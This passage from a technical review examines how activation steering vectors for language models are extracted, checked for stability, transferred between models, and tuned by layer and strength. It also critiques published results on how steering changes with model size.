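Even when the script finds the right token, the position affects what the vector captures. Braun and colleagues point out that when the prompt already contains the answer, the model is computing what comes next at the answer token, and computing the answer itself one token earlier. They suggest this is one reason vectors from the two positions differ so much.

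How many pairs are enough? Braun took 500 pairs for each behaviour, drew random subsets from them 25 times at each size, and compared each subset's vector with the vector from all 500. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These figures flatter the small samples, because every subset is part of the 500 pairs in the comparison. Suppose that each pair's difference is a shared direction plus independent noise. Two separate sets of n pairs then give vectors with a cosine of about

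1 / (1 + s/n)

where s is the variance of the noise divided by the squared length of the shared direction. Under this assumption, Braun's 0.9 corresponds to an s of about 31, and two separate sets of 100 pairs would agree only to about 0.76. With 5 to 30 pairs, Braun and colleagues found that vectors from the same prompt type varied so much that they couldn't compare prompt types at all.

Finally, the script has to combine the differences into one vector. Averaging them gives the same vector as subtracting one class's average activation from the other's, so it doesn't matter which positive example is paired with which negative one. Some software instead takes the first principal component, whose sign is arbitrary. The software must then choose which direction represents more of the behaviour, and if it chooses wrongly in a new model, a positive coefficient will suppress the behaviour. The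 two methods can also produce vectors that differ by more than their sign. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) computed both vectors from the same 50 pairs for five traits in two models, and the cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

### Predicting whether the vector will work

An experimenter can learn a good deal about a vector before steering with it. One useful check is whether the individual differences agree. If Δᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ is the difference for pair i, the mean cosine similarity is

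c = mean of cos(Δᵢ, v)

In the two-number example from earlier, the differences were (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, 0), and their average v was (2, 0). Their cosines with v are 0.89, 0.89 and 1, so c is 0.93. Differences in real data agree much less, so they partly cancel and the average is shorter. In Braun's most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as v, so c was around 0.5. In the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, so c was below about 0.25.

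Agreement alone doesn't guarantee that the two classes are distinct, because activations may vary along v by much more than the behaviour shifts them. The discriminability index d′ compares the two. Project every activation onto v, and let m⁺ and m⁻ be the averages of the two classes and s⁺² and s⁻² their variances. Then

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(s⁺² + s⁻²))

In the example, projecting onto v keeps only the first number of each activation. These numbers are 3, 4 and 2 for the positive examples and 1, 2 and 0 for the negative ones. The averages are 3 and 1, both variances are 1, and d′ is 2. If the numbers were instead 5, 3 and 1 for the positive examples and 3, 1 and −1 for the negative ones, every difference would be the same, so v and c wouldn't change. But both variances would be 4, and d′ would fall to 1.

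Braun and colleagues tested both measures on Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13, building each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 held-out questions. Across the 36 datasets, higher c and higher d′ each correlated with larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. The thesis reports that all of these rank correlations were statistically significant, but it uses the same model and datasets, so it adds little independent evidence.

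Disagreement may be linked to effect size partly because it makes v shorter. A coefficient of 1 then adds less to the activation, and a smaller change should have a smaller effect whatever its direction. The link with anti-steerable inputs is harder to explain this way, because shortening a vector shouldn't reverse its effect.

The measures are also unreliable for choosing between prompt types. Adding instructions made the differences agree much better, and when the prompt didn't include an answer, ten pairs were often enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector, but steering didn't improve. This is probably because the instructions add a similar difference to every pair, which raises the agreement even if that difference has little to do with the behaviour.

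Bhattarai and Alhanai provide the best evidence that such measures work beyond Llama 2. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets on persona, truthfulness and safety, and built vectors at many layers of six chat models. Alongside c they tested a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of h⁺ + total variance of h⁻)

This resembles d′ but counts variation in every direction, not only along v. The table gives the correlations with steerability over all combinations of dataset and layer.

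| Model | SNR, linear | SNR, rank | c, linear | c, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai call SNR the best predictor, but c has a slightly higher rank correlation in all six models, and either measure will do. With data pooled across the models, both measures had rank correlations with steerability of about 0.7 after controlling for layer and 0.56 after controlling for dataset. They are probably better, then, at identifying promising behaviours than at finding the best layer for a given behaviour.

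To see why separation predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations with a known true direction for the behaviour. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the average difference matched that direction, but only −0.33 with the number of other features present. This suggests that vectors with a low SNR often fail because they point the wrong way. The evidence is correlational, and the tests on real models covered only multiple-choice answers.

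Billa tried a different predictor, logit-lens accuracy, which is the share of prompts for which the logit lens gives the right next word at a given layer. Each concept was a simple two-way distinction, such as Europe or Asia, tested with matched prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy for Europe or Asia peaked at 0.41, and steering raised the target's probability by up to 0.20. For ancient or modern, both figures were zero. Across about two dozen concepts, the rank correlation between peak accuracy and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, and Llama 3.1 8B.

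Concepts like ancient or modern, which have no accuracy and no effect, make the correlation look stronger than it is. Among concepts with a peak accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was still at least 0.84 in the Qwen and Llama models, but only about 0.5 in Pythia (9 concepts left) and Gemma (12 left). Matching the prompts was also essential, since the correlation was just 0.18 when Billa compared tasks with different formats and numbers of possible answers.

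Billa argues that steering a model towards a word works when converting the vector itself into token scores gives that word a high score. For odd and even numbers, logit-lens accuracy reached 0.27 in Gemma, but steering barely changed the answer because more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher on the vector than "odd" did.

Steering can still work for broader behaviours when logit-lens accuracy is low, because a tendency such as sycophancy doesn't correspond to a single next word. In the four transformer families that Billa examined, accuracy stayed at zero for roughly the first 70% to 80% of the layers, but the best layer for steering the behaviours that Tan and colleagues studied in Llama 2 7B was layer 13 of 32. For single-word concepts, the measure takes little compute and carries over between models. Accuracy in Qwen2.5 1.5B predicted steering effects in Llama 3.1 8B with a rank correlation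 of 0.85.

A trained classifier is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In Billa's tests on Gemma, a classifier could tell the target answers from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including layers where steering did nothing. With 2,304 numbers per activation, a classifier can nearly always find some direction that separates two groups. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer where the classifier was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. Braun also found that classifiers could separate the two classes with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that steering hardly changed. It's safer to measure separation along the vector that will be added.

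### Different vectors, same behaviour

Suppose the diagnostics look good and the new model responds to steering just as the original did. It is tempting to conclude that both vectors capture the same internal representation. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that behaviour can't establish this even within a single model. For a small enough push, the model's output scores o change roughly in proportion to it:

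o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here J is a matrix that gives the effect of each number in the activation on each output score. If some nonzero vector n has no effect, so that Jn = 0, then J(v + cn) = Jv for every number c, and infinitely many vectors steer identically to v. For example, if the activation has two numbers and the output depends only on the first, then (2, 0), (2, 5) and (2, −40) are interchangeable.

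The algebra is right, but it's less clear that real models contain such an n. J differs from prompt to prompt, and two vectors are fully equivalent only if their difference has no effect on any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of inert directions from how activations vary over 200 prompts. Activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 independent directions, so in Llama 3.1 8B, where each activation has 4,096 numbers, this method would find thousands of apparently inert directions even if the model were sensitive to them. They acknowledge they haven't shown that directions with little variation also have no effect.

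Their main experiment has a similar weakness. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, they added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to v, and classifiers found almost no change in the steered text, but a vector of length 1 may be too short to matter. In an appendix, however, they used perpendicular vectors as long as v, and these moved the output scores 54% to 84% as far as v did in Llama and 85% to 105% as far in Qwen.

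Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector to v changed the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of equal length. But replacing v means both removing one vector and adding another. If these two steps move the scores equally far in unrelated directions, together they move them √2 times as far as either step alone. The ratio would then be 0.71 even if no directions were inert. Qwen's five ratios all lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

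The practical warning still holds, and Braun and colleagues' prompt types are better evidence for it. Some of their vectors were nearly perpendicular but had similar average effects. A matching average is therefore weak evidence that an experimenter has found the same representation, and a low cosine similarity with the original vector is weak evidence that the replication failed. Comparing effects on individual inputs is more informative, because Braun and colleagues' vectors differed in those effects.

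### Carrying a vector from one model to another

Vector transfer tests more directly whether two models encode a behaviour in corresponding ways. Theory gives some reason to expect a linear map to work. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two models always produce the same output scores, their final activations must be related by a linear map plus a constant, under mild technical conditions. It also proves an approximate version for models that nearly agree. The theorem covers only the last layer, but most steering happens in earlier layers. The paper also transferred safety classifiers between families, from Qwen 7B to Mistral 7B. This shows that such a map can preserve the information a classifier reads from a model's activations, but doesn't show that it can be used to steer the model.

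Yenugula (2026), in *Wiring Beats Blending*, fitted a linear map from Pythia 1.4B's activations to Pythia 410M's. The conditions were favourable, because the two models have the same number of layers, tokeniser and training data. Fitted on 8,000 text sequences and tested on 2,000 others, the map explained 84% of the variance on average. A map limited to rotation and one overall change of scale explained 72%, so most of the relation between the two models' activations is a change of coordinates. The models' weights matched far less well. Even for the token embeddings, the easiest weights to compare, a linear map explained only 25% to 39% of the variance.

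A map can explain a high percentage of the variation in the activations and still lose a particular vector. If topic and wording account for 99% of the variation and politeness for 1%, a map could lose politeness entirely and still score 99%. Ridge regression, the usual fitting method, makes this more likely because it shrinks the map most in directions that vary little in the fitting text, and neutral text may hardly vary at all in the behaviour of interest.

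*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) shows that results can be uneven within one family. It took vectors from Gemma 2 2B that change the language of a reply and transferred them to Gemma 2 9B. For some languages, the transferred vector worked about as well as one extracted in the larger model. For others it did almost nothing, and few languages fell in between, so an average would describe hardly any of them.

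Some failures come from the arithmetic. The constant b in a fitted map should be left out when moving a steering vector. *Model Stitching* omits it, but the formula in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* adds it to the mapped vector. In the earlier two-number example, the map turned (2, 0) into (0, 4), with the behaviour in the second number. If b were (3, 1), adding it would give (3, 5), which changes the unrelated first number and pushes the behaviour further than intended.

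Classifier directions need their own transfer rule. A steering vector is a displacement added to an activation, while a classifier's direction is a set of weights that turns an activation into a score. If model B's activations are twice as large as model A's, the steering vector must double, but the classifier's weights must halve to give the same score. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* therefore fits a second map from model B back to model A and transfers classifiers with its transpose. Applying the steering rule to a classifier direction may give a poor result even when the map is good.

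Tests of a transferred vector also need controls, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) controls for this well. It fits a rotation between two models on the vectors for one set of words and tests it on words with different stems. It then compares the transferred vector with the second model's own vector, a random direction, and a vector produced by a rotation fitted to mismatched words. If the transferred vector works better than the one from the mismatched rotation, the correspondence between the models matters. The effect of the second model's own vector is a reference for how large an effect to expect.

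### Extracting the vector again

When a vector has little effect in a new model, the simplest first check is whether extracting it again gives the same vector. bamdad's *Same recipe, different curves* describes a case where this check changed the conclusion. A formality vector extracted from 69 contrastive pairs worked in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but in Mistral 7B no coefficient made the text more formal. When bamdad re-extracted the Mistral vector several times from random 70% samples of the pairs, the resulting vectors had pairwise cosines of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69. Sentiment vectors extracted from Mistral in the same way agreed at 0.95 and steered it successfully. The problem was the formality vector, so its lack of effect was not evidence that Mistral resists steering.

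bamdad concludes that the Mistral vector was pure noise and that more data couldn't have fixed it. That goes a little too far. The software used principal components, whose sign is arbitrary, so a cosine of −0.81 may mean that two extractions found nearly the same axis and labelled its ends differently. The −0.29 does show that the axis was unstable as well. But Qwen's formality vectors also agreed at only 0.64 with 70% of the pairs, and at 0.97 with 90%. bamdad reports no 90% test for Mistral's, so more pairs might have helped. Averaging the differences would at least have removed the doubt about the sign.

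Overlap between the samples inflates these cosines too. Two 90% samples must share at least 80% of the pairs, so they would agree fairly well even if the pairs had little in common. A stricter test splits the pairs at random into two halves with no overlap, extracts a vector from each, and repeats this with perhaps twenty different splits. If the average cosine between halves is r, then under the noise model above, two new sets of the full size would agree at about

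2r / (1 + r)

so halves that agree at 0.6 imply about 0.75 for the full set. This correction applies to averaged differences, not to principal components. Repeating the test after swapping the positive and negative labels in a random half of the pairs shows how large a cosine can arise by chance.

A vector can be stable without capturing the intended behaviour. For example, if the behaviour always appears as answer (A), every sample of pairs will give a vector for the letter A. If the vector is unstable, researchers need more or better pairs before they draw a conclusion about the model. If the vector is stable and separates the classes well but steering still doesn't change the behaviour, the next things to check are the layer and the coefficient.

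## Choosing the layer and strength for each model

An experimenter with a valid steering vector for a new model still has to choose which layer to add it to and how strongly, and the original paper's layer and coefficient are rarely a good guide.

### One coefficient, different doses

Relative strength puts doses in different models on a common scale. If ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of the unsteered activations at the chosen layer, the relative strength is

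η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

*Steering Under Compression* (2026) measured r halfway through four chat models. For a vector of length 1, the table shows what a coefficient of 2 does in each model and which coefficient would give η = 0.2.

| Model | Layer | r | η at a coefficient of 2 | Coefficient for η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 32 | 9.4 | 0.21 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 of 32 | 10.4 | 0.19 | 2.1 |
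| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 of 28 | 267.1 | 0.007 | 53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 of 42 | 403.3 | 0.005 | 81 |

The relative length matters because the attention and feed-forward steps in these models begin by rescaling their input to a standard length. If the activation and the added vector were both twice as long, the next step would receive the same input. The added vector changes that input by turning the activation. A vector perpendicular to the activation turns it by about 11 degrees at η = 0.2 and by 45 degrees at η = 1.

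*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) matched the relative steering strength in a Llama and a Qwen model by using a coefficient of 2 for Llama and 60 for Qwen. The effects were similar in both models.

*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) needed coefficients of 8 to 14 in Llama and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma. Longer activation vectors in Gemma are a more likely cause of this gap than the paper's main explanation, which is that only one of the two models' sparse autoencoders stores its feature directions at length 1. The paper's formula divides every direction by its length before adding it, so that difference should have no effect.

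A difference of averages corrects for some of this if the experimenter doesn't rescale it, because it tends to be longer where activations are longer. In three layers of a Qwen vision-language model, *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) found average activation lengths of 244 to 391 and vector lengths of 33 to 59. Adding such a vector with a coefficient of 1 gives an η of about 0.14, so η = 1 would require adding roughly seven times the difference found in the data. But the correction is far from exact. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) found that the same raw coefficient gave relative strengths from 0.12 to 0.27 across the Qwen3 models.

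Activations also get longer with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 4.4 in Qwen3 8B over the layers it analysed, and *Angular Steering* (2025) found different growth patterns even within one model family. In the 2B model that *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steered, the length jumped from about 75 at layer 22 to 188 at layer 24. A fixed set of coefficients that suited layer 22 was therefore badly off at layer 24, where the paper's measure of steerability collapsed.

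### Measuring the typical activation length

The average r can mislead. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the first token's activation in Llama 3.1 8B can be 310 times as long as the others. The cause is a handful of entries that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest, as Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026). These entries often occur at the first token, a full stop or a line break, and they stay much the same across texts.

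Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the first activation is 300 times as long as each of the other 99. Including it makes the average length about four times too large, so an experimenter who aims for η = 0.2 will steer the ordinary tokens at about 0.8. The fix is to leave out the first token, or to average over only the steered tokens, and to report which tokens went into r.

One average is usually good enough for the remaining tokens, but less so in Gemma. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured activation lengths at the last token of thousands of TruthfulQA answers in eight models. From the fourth layer on, the standard deviation of the lengths was at most 15% of their average. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found similarly steady lengths in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen, but much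 more variation in Gemma. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids the problem by scaling the added vector to each token's activation length. That is a slightly different intervention, so a replication should use the same version as the original.

Wu and colleagues warn that even a carefully calculated η doesn't guarantee an equal effect. If one huge entry contributes a length of 100 to the activation and all the others together contribute 10, an added vector of length 5 has an η of only 0.05, but it is half as long as the part of the activation that varies with the text. Relative strength is therefore best treated as a starting point for the search in a new model. The experimenter calculates η for the original result, multiplies it by the new model's r, divides by the length of the new vector, and searches above and below that value.

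### Matching the layer

The same layer number can correspond to quite different depths in different models, as with the Eiffel Tower vector. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses layer 20 in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model and 48% of the way through the 9B model.

Choosing a layer by fractional depth is better than reusing the same layer number, but still unreliable. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) ran contrastive activation addition on four chat models and chose the best layer for each of seven behaviours. The chosen layers were 35% to 52% of the way through Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B. The most common choice in Llama 2 was layer 13, which corresponds to layer 11 in Qwen2.5 by fractional depth, but the best layers in Qwen2.5 were 17 to 19.

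The best layer depends on the behaviour too. Using one method on Qwen2.5 3B, *SteeringSafety* (2025) selected layers 9, 15 and 25 for three behaviours. Wu and colleagues steered towards concepts such as Paris or Einstein and measured the probability of related words. They first picked a layer two-thirds of the way through the model by hand, but the layer later selected was about 80% of the way through in every Qwen3 model up to 14B.

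That last result is at the edge of the search grid, which included only 40%, 60% and 80%, so the real best may lie beyond it. A separate sweep by Wu and colleagues, which went up to 90%, also favoured late layers. The same caution applies to *SteeringSafety*, where the coefficients selected most often were the largest and smallest magnitudes available, 3 and 1. In either case, the experimenter should widen the grid before drawing conclusions about the model.

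### How the effect changes with strength

Increasing the steering coefficient doesn't always strengthen the target behaviour. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of words, then tests the predictions on eleven real language models. As the coefficient grows, the probability of most words related to the target rises, peaks and then falls, while the probability of a few keeps rising. When the coefficient is very large, the added vector is much larger than the original activation, and the model produces the same few words regardless of the prompt.

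Their theory also describes how steering raises a model's prediction error. A perfectly trained model is already at its lowest error, so a tiny push in any direction changes the error very little. For small coefficients, the increase in error grows with the square of the coefficient, so doubling the coefficient roughly quadruples the increase. In the real models, the error followed the same U-shape around zero but levelled off at large strengths.

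A copied coefficient can therefore fail because it is either too small or past the peak. Trying half and double the value is a quick way to tell which.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output visibly breaks down, then choosing the best value below it that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, ran a similar search for personality traits in 14 models. They point out that searching in steps of one raw unit is impractical if the best strength is 60,000 units away, so they define a unit as half the distance between the average activations for a trait and its opposite. They increased the coefficient one unit at a time and stopped when average fluency fell below 95% of its unsteered level, when too many individual answers became clumsy, or when the answers stopped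 changing.

The best strength for raising openness in Gemma 3 12B was 8 units, or four times the full difference between the two averages. A grid that ended at twice the difference would have missed it. With the wider search, steering beat a strong prompting method in 11 of the 14 models, although prompting had done better in an earlier study with similar vectors. Blas and colleagues attribute the reversal to the wider search, but they also changed how they extracted the vectors and which tokens they steered, so the search may not explain all of it.

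### The cost of tuning on the test questions

A wide search creates a statistical problem if the experimenter reports the best score on the same questions used to find it. Suppose someone tries five coefficients at each of nine layers, on 100 questions, and none of the 45 settings has any real effect. The model's true accuracy is 50% throughout. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of

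√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. The highest of 45 independent results is on average about 2.2 standard errors above the true value, so the best setting will appear to gain about 11 points by chance. On new questions, its expected gain is zero.

Real settings aren't independent, because neighbouring layers and coefficients change many of the same answers. If the 45 settings behaved like 10 independent ones, the expected gain by chance would be about 8 points. Using more questions also reduces this gain. With 1,500 questions, it would be less than 3 points even if all 45 settings were independent.

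Choosing the settings on one set of questions and reporting the result on another removes the bias altogether. Some methods also use the test answers in less obvious ways, for instance by picking the best layer for each input. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four of its nine ways of selecting layers use test labels, as does one of the two versions of a fifth. Results from these methods can show how much room for improvement exists, but nobody could achieve them on questions without known answers.

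### Freezing the settings before the final test

Raj separates the data for each step more strictly than most steering papers do. Each behaviour has one set of questions for extracting the vector, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. These sets contain 900, 300 and 300 questions for sycophancy, but only 204, 68 and 68 for corrigibility.

Raj chooses the layer first, starting by trying coefficients of 1 and −1 at every layer to find where their results differ most. Raj then tests coefficients from −2 to 2 at nine layers around that one and picks the layer with the largest combined gain from steering towards and away from the behaviour.

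Raj then chooses the coefficient at that layer only, this time also considering general ability, measured as accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). A coefficient qualifies if, on all three tests, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy shows a drop no larger than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj selects the qualifying coefficient with the largest behavioural gain, or zero if none improves the behaviour.

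Raj then freezes the layer and coefficient and tests them on new questions. A setting passes if the confidence interval for its behavioural gain lies above zero and all three ability tests again stay within the budget. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 cases per budget.

| Budget | Cases with a nonzero coefficient | Survived | Share of nonzero cases | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
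| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The behavioural gains held up well on the held-out questions. Across the 109 distinct settings, the rank correlation between gains on the selection questions and gains on the held-out ones was 0.945, and the average gain in the probability of the target answer fell only from 0.125 to 0.124. The effects were evidently large enough that lucky picks mattered little. Control directions of the same length had almost no effect.

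With the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 nonzero settings kept their behavioural gain, but only 9 passed the ability tests again. The other 15 may have been harmless. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, half for better and half for worse. The true change is zero, but its standard error is √(0.05 / 1,500), or 0.58 points, so the confidence interval reaches about 1.1 points below the estimate, which is more than the budget allows. A harmless setting would therefore fail more often than not, and one that passed the first time by luck would need luck again to pass the retest. Raj acknowledges that results under the strict budget may reflect uncertainty as much as lost ability.

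The overall percentages hide differences between the models. With the 1-point budget, Mistral did best: 4 of its 5 nonzero settings survived, while none of Llama 2's 3 did. With the 3-point budget, Mistral did worst, at 8 of 14, and Qwen2.5 did best, at 12 of 14. But Qwen2.5 also had the smallest average gain, 0.081, about half of Llama 2's 0.168, so a high survival rate may only mean that the steering was weak. The benchmark that limited the coefficient was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the other three, so a replication that checked only one of them could accept settings that the other would rule out.

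Settings that passed the three protected tests could still harm the models in other ways. With the settings from the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths, fell by 10 points on average. The test used only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and this effect grew with η (a rank correlation of 0.82). Llama 3.1 alone had trouble finishing free-form answers. When Raj steered it away from refusal, 7 of 24 answers were still running after 4,096 tokens.

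The behavioural gains didn't always carry over either. In free-form answers, sycophancy changed as intended in both directions, but hallucination increased whether Raj steered to raise or lower it. In a separate test on Mistral, a vector extracted from questions about language research to reduce sycophancy slightly increased it on political questions.

Choosing the layer and coefficient together would be better. Raj picked the layer only by its effect on behaviour, so another layer might have given nearly the same gain with fewer side effects.

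### Shortening the search

Starting with a coarse scan reduces the number of runs. In a 32-layer model, testing eight nonzero coefficients at every layer takes 256 runs, while Raj's two-stage search takes at most 136.

Choosing layers by the discriminability index d′, which measures how well the two classes of activation separate along the steering vector, saves far more. Experimenters can calculate d′ at every layer from the activations they already collected for the vector. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on five behaviours in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. The full search covered 22 layers and five coefficients, or 110 runs. Searching only the layer with the highest d′ took 5 runs and recovered a median of 83% of the improvement. Searching the top three layers took 15 runs and recovered 97%.

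This is more encouraging than the correlations of Bhattarai and Alhanai, which suggested that separation was better for comparing behaviours than for comparing layers. However, the medians don't show that the shortlist sometimes fell well short of the full search. For hallucination in Llama 3.1, the top three layers raised the score from 36% to 66%, while the full search reached 80%. Each final test had only 50 questions, so the typical gap of 2 points between the shortlist and the full search is a single question.

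For free-form answers, how well the shortcut works depends on which activations are used to build the vector. With activations averaged over the whole response, the top layer recovered 89% of the improvement and the top three recovered all of it. With activations from only the last token of the response, the top layer recovered 33% and the top three recovered 90%. An experimenter using last-token vectors should therefore search more layers.

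*TopoSteer* (2026) also ranks layers without any steering runs, using the spread of the differences between paired activations. A few outliers can inflate this score, so the paper also reports how much of it comes from the largest gap. With any ranking method, the shortlisted settings still need to be compared on a selection set, and the chosen setting needs a final test on separate data.

### When the code applies a different edit

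Two programs can use the same layer number and coefficient but steer a model differently, often because they number layers differently. For example, Hugging Face's Transformers library returns a list of activations in which entry 0 holds the token embeddings. Entry 13 is therefore the input to layer 13 (counting from 0), not its output. Someone who extracts a vector from that entry and adds it to the output of layer 13 is applying it one layer too late.

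*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) illustrates how much the exact position can matter, though for sparse autoencoders rather than steering vectors. An autoencoder trained on the output of layer 13 in Gemma 3 1B left 12% of the variance unexplained there, but 21% at the layer's input. Another, trained on the output of a feed-forward network in Llama 3.2 1B, left 35% unexplained at that output and 108% in the residual stream, which is worse than always predicting the average activation.

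The dose also depends on which tokens are steered. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer every token of the prompt, Blas and colleagues steer every token of the answer, and Hundia and colleagues, in their multiple-choice tests, steer only the bracket before the answer letter. When Blas and colleagues steered only every second token of the answer, the effect weakened. While writing, models usually store their earlier computations and process one new token at a time, so code that selects tokens by their position in the full text may steer the prompt but skip the answer without raising an error.

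Rescaling the vector causes a similar mismatch. Raj gives all seven behaviour vectors at a layer the same length before applying the coefficient, so a coefficient of 1.5 from that paper gives a different steering strength when applied to a vector at its original length.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, is a less certain cause. Wu and colleagues steered Qwen3 32B in 8-bit and in the usual 16-bit form and got effects of 4.9 and 4.3, with overlapping confidence intervals. *Rule vs. Consequence* claims that 4-bit storage makes activations much longer, citing lengths of about 430 in its Qwen model and about 50 in 16-bit models. If those are different models, the comparison is weak evidence, since Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 differ by more than that in the table above. It is safest to measure r at the precision used for steering.

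A short test catches most of these errors. The experimenter runs one prompt with and without steering, records the activations just after the edit, and subtracts the unsteered activations from the steered ones. Apart from rounding, the difference should be αv at every token meant to be steered and zero at the others. The experimenter should repeat the check on an answer token during generation, with the same preceding text in both runs.

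## Testing whether steering weakens or strengthens with model size

When a steering vector has less effect on a 70B model than on a 7B one, the larger model may be harder to steer, or the steering applied to it may have been weaker. Published results conflict on whether steering weakens or strengthens with model size, and most of them can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A decline in Llama 2

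The main evidence for a decline comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They ran contrastive activation addition on the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models, using multiple-choice questions about refusing harmful requests. They tried every layer, took the largest change in the probability of the intended answer, and fitted the curve

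y = 0.081 + 2.4 · exp(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives 0.208 at 7B, 0.091 at 13B and 0.081 at 70B.

The fitted curve has three adjustable numbers, and there were only three model sizes to fit. A curve of this shape can pass exactly through almost any three falling values, so a good fit is no evidence that steering follows it. The curve also fails outside the measured range. At 1B it predicts a probability change of 1.66, but a probability can't change by more than 1. For large models it levels off at 0.081, which is just the 70B result.

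Apart from the curve, the evidence is three measurements of one behaviour, and about 92% of the fall happens between 7B and 13B. Ali and colleagues also report no search over steering strength, and they list scaling up the vector as future work.

*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), by Hao, Panda, Ali and colleagues, varied the steering strength in Llama 3 8B and 70B. Averaged over many behaviours, the effect peaked at a coefficient of about 2 in the 8B model and about 6 in the 70B model, and the peak was the same height in both. The two curves looked similar in shape, but the 70B curve covered a wider range of coefficients.

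A stretch like that could produce the decline in Llama 2. If the effect at first rises roughly in proportion to the coefficient, stretching the curve threefold cuts the effect of any small fixed coefficient to about a third. In Llama 2, the effect at 70B was 39% of the effect at 7B. Nobody has shown that Llama 2's curve stretches this way, but results at a fixed coefficient can't rule it out.

Hao and colleagues also conclude that larger models tolerate steering better, because the 70B model's answers stayed coherent at higher strengths. But in their MMLU results, at a coefficient of 2 and with vectors built from 89 examples, the 8B model's score rose by 3.7% while the 70B model's fell by 8.4%.

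### Increases in Pythia, Gemma and Qwen

Billa found that steering strengthened with model size in Pythia, a series of models that differ in size but share their training data. Billa used the 23 two-way concepts that worked with Pythia's tokeniser.

| Pythia model | "Steerable" concepts (of 23) | Mean steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 6 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 7 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 9 | 0.030 |
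| 6.9B | 9 | 0.037 |

The label "steerable" is misleading because Billa applies it to any concept whose peak logit-lens accuracy, the predictor discussed earlier, is above 0.1. The middle column therefore counts the concepts predicted to steer well, whether or not they did. The last column gives the measured rise in the target word's probability, which has no steady trend with model size. Billa describes a 3.4-fold increase from the smallest model to the largest, but the 410M model already did as well as the 6.9B one, so the data show only that the 160M model steers poorly.

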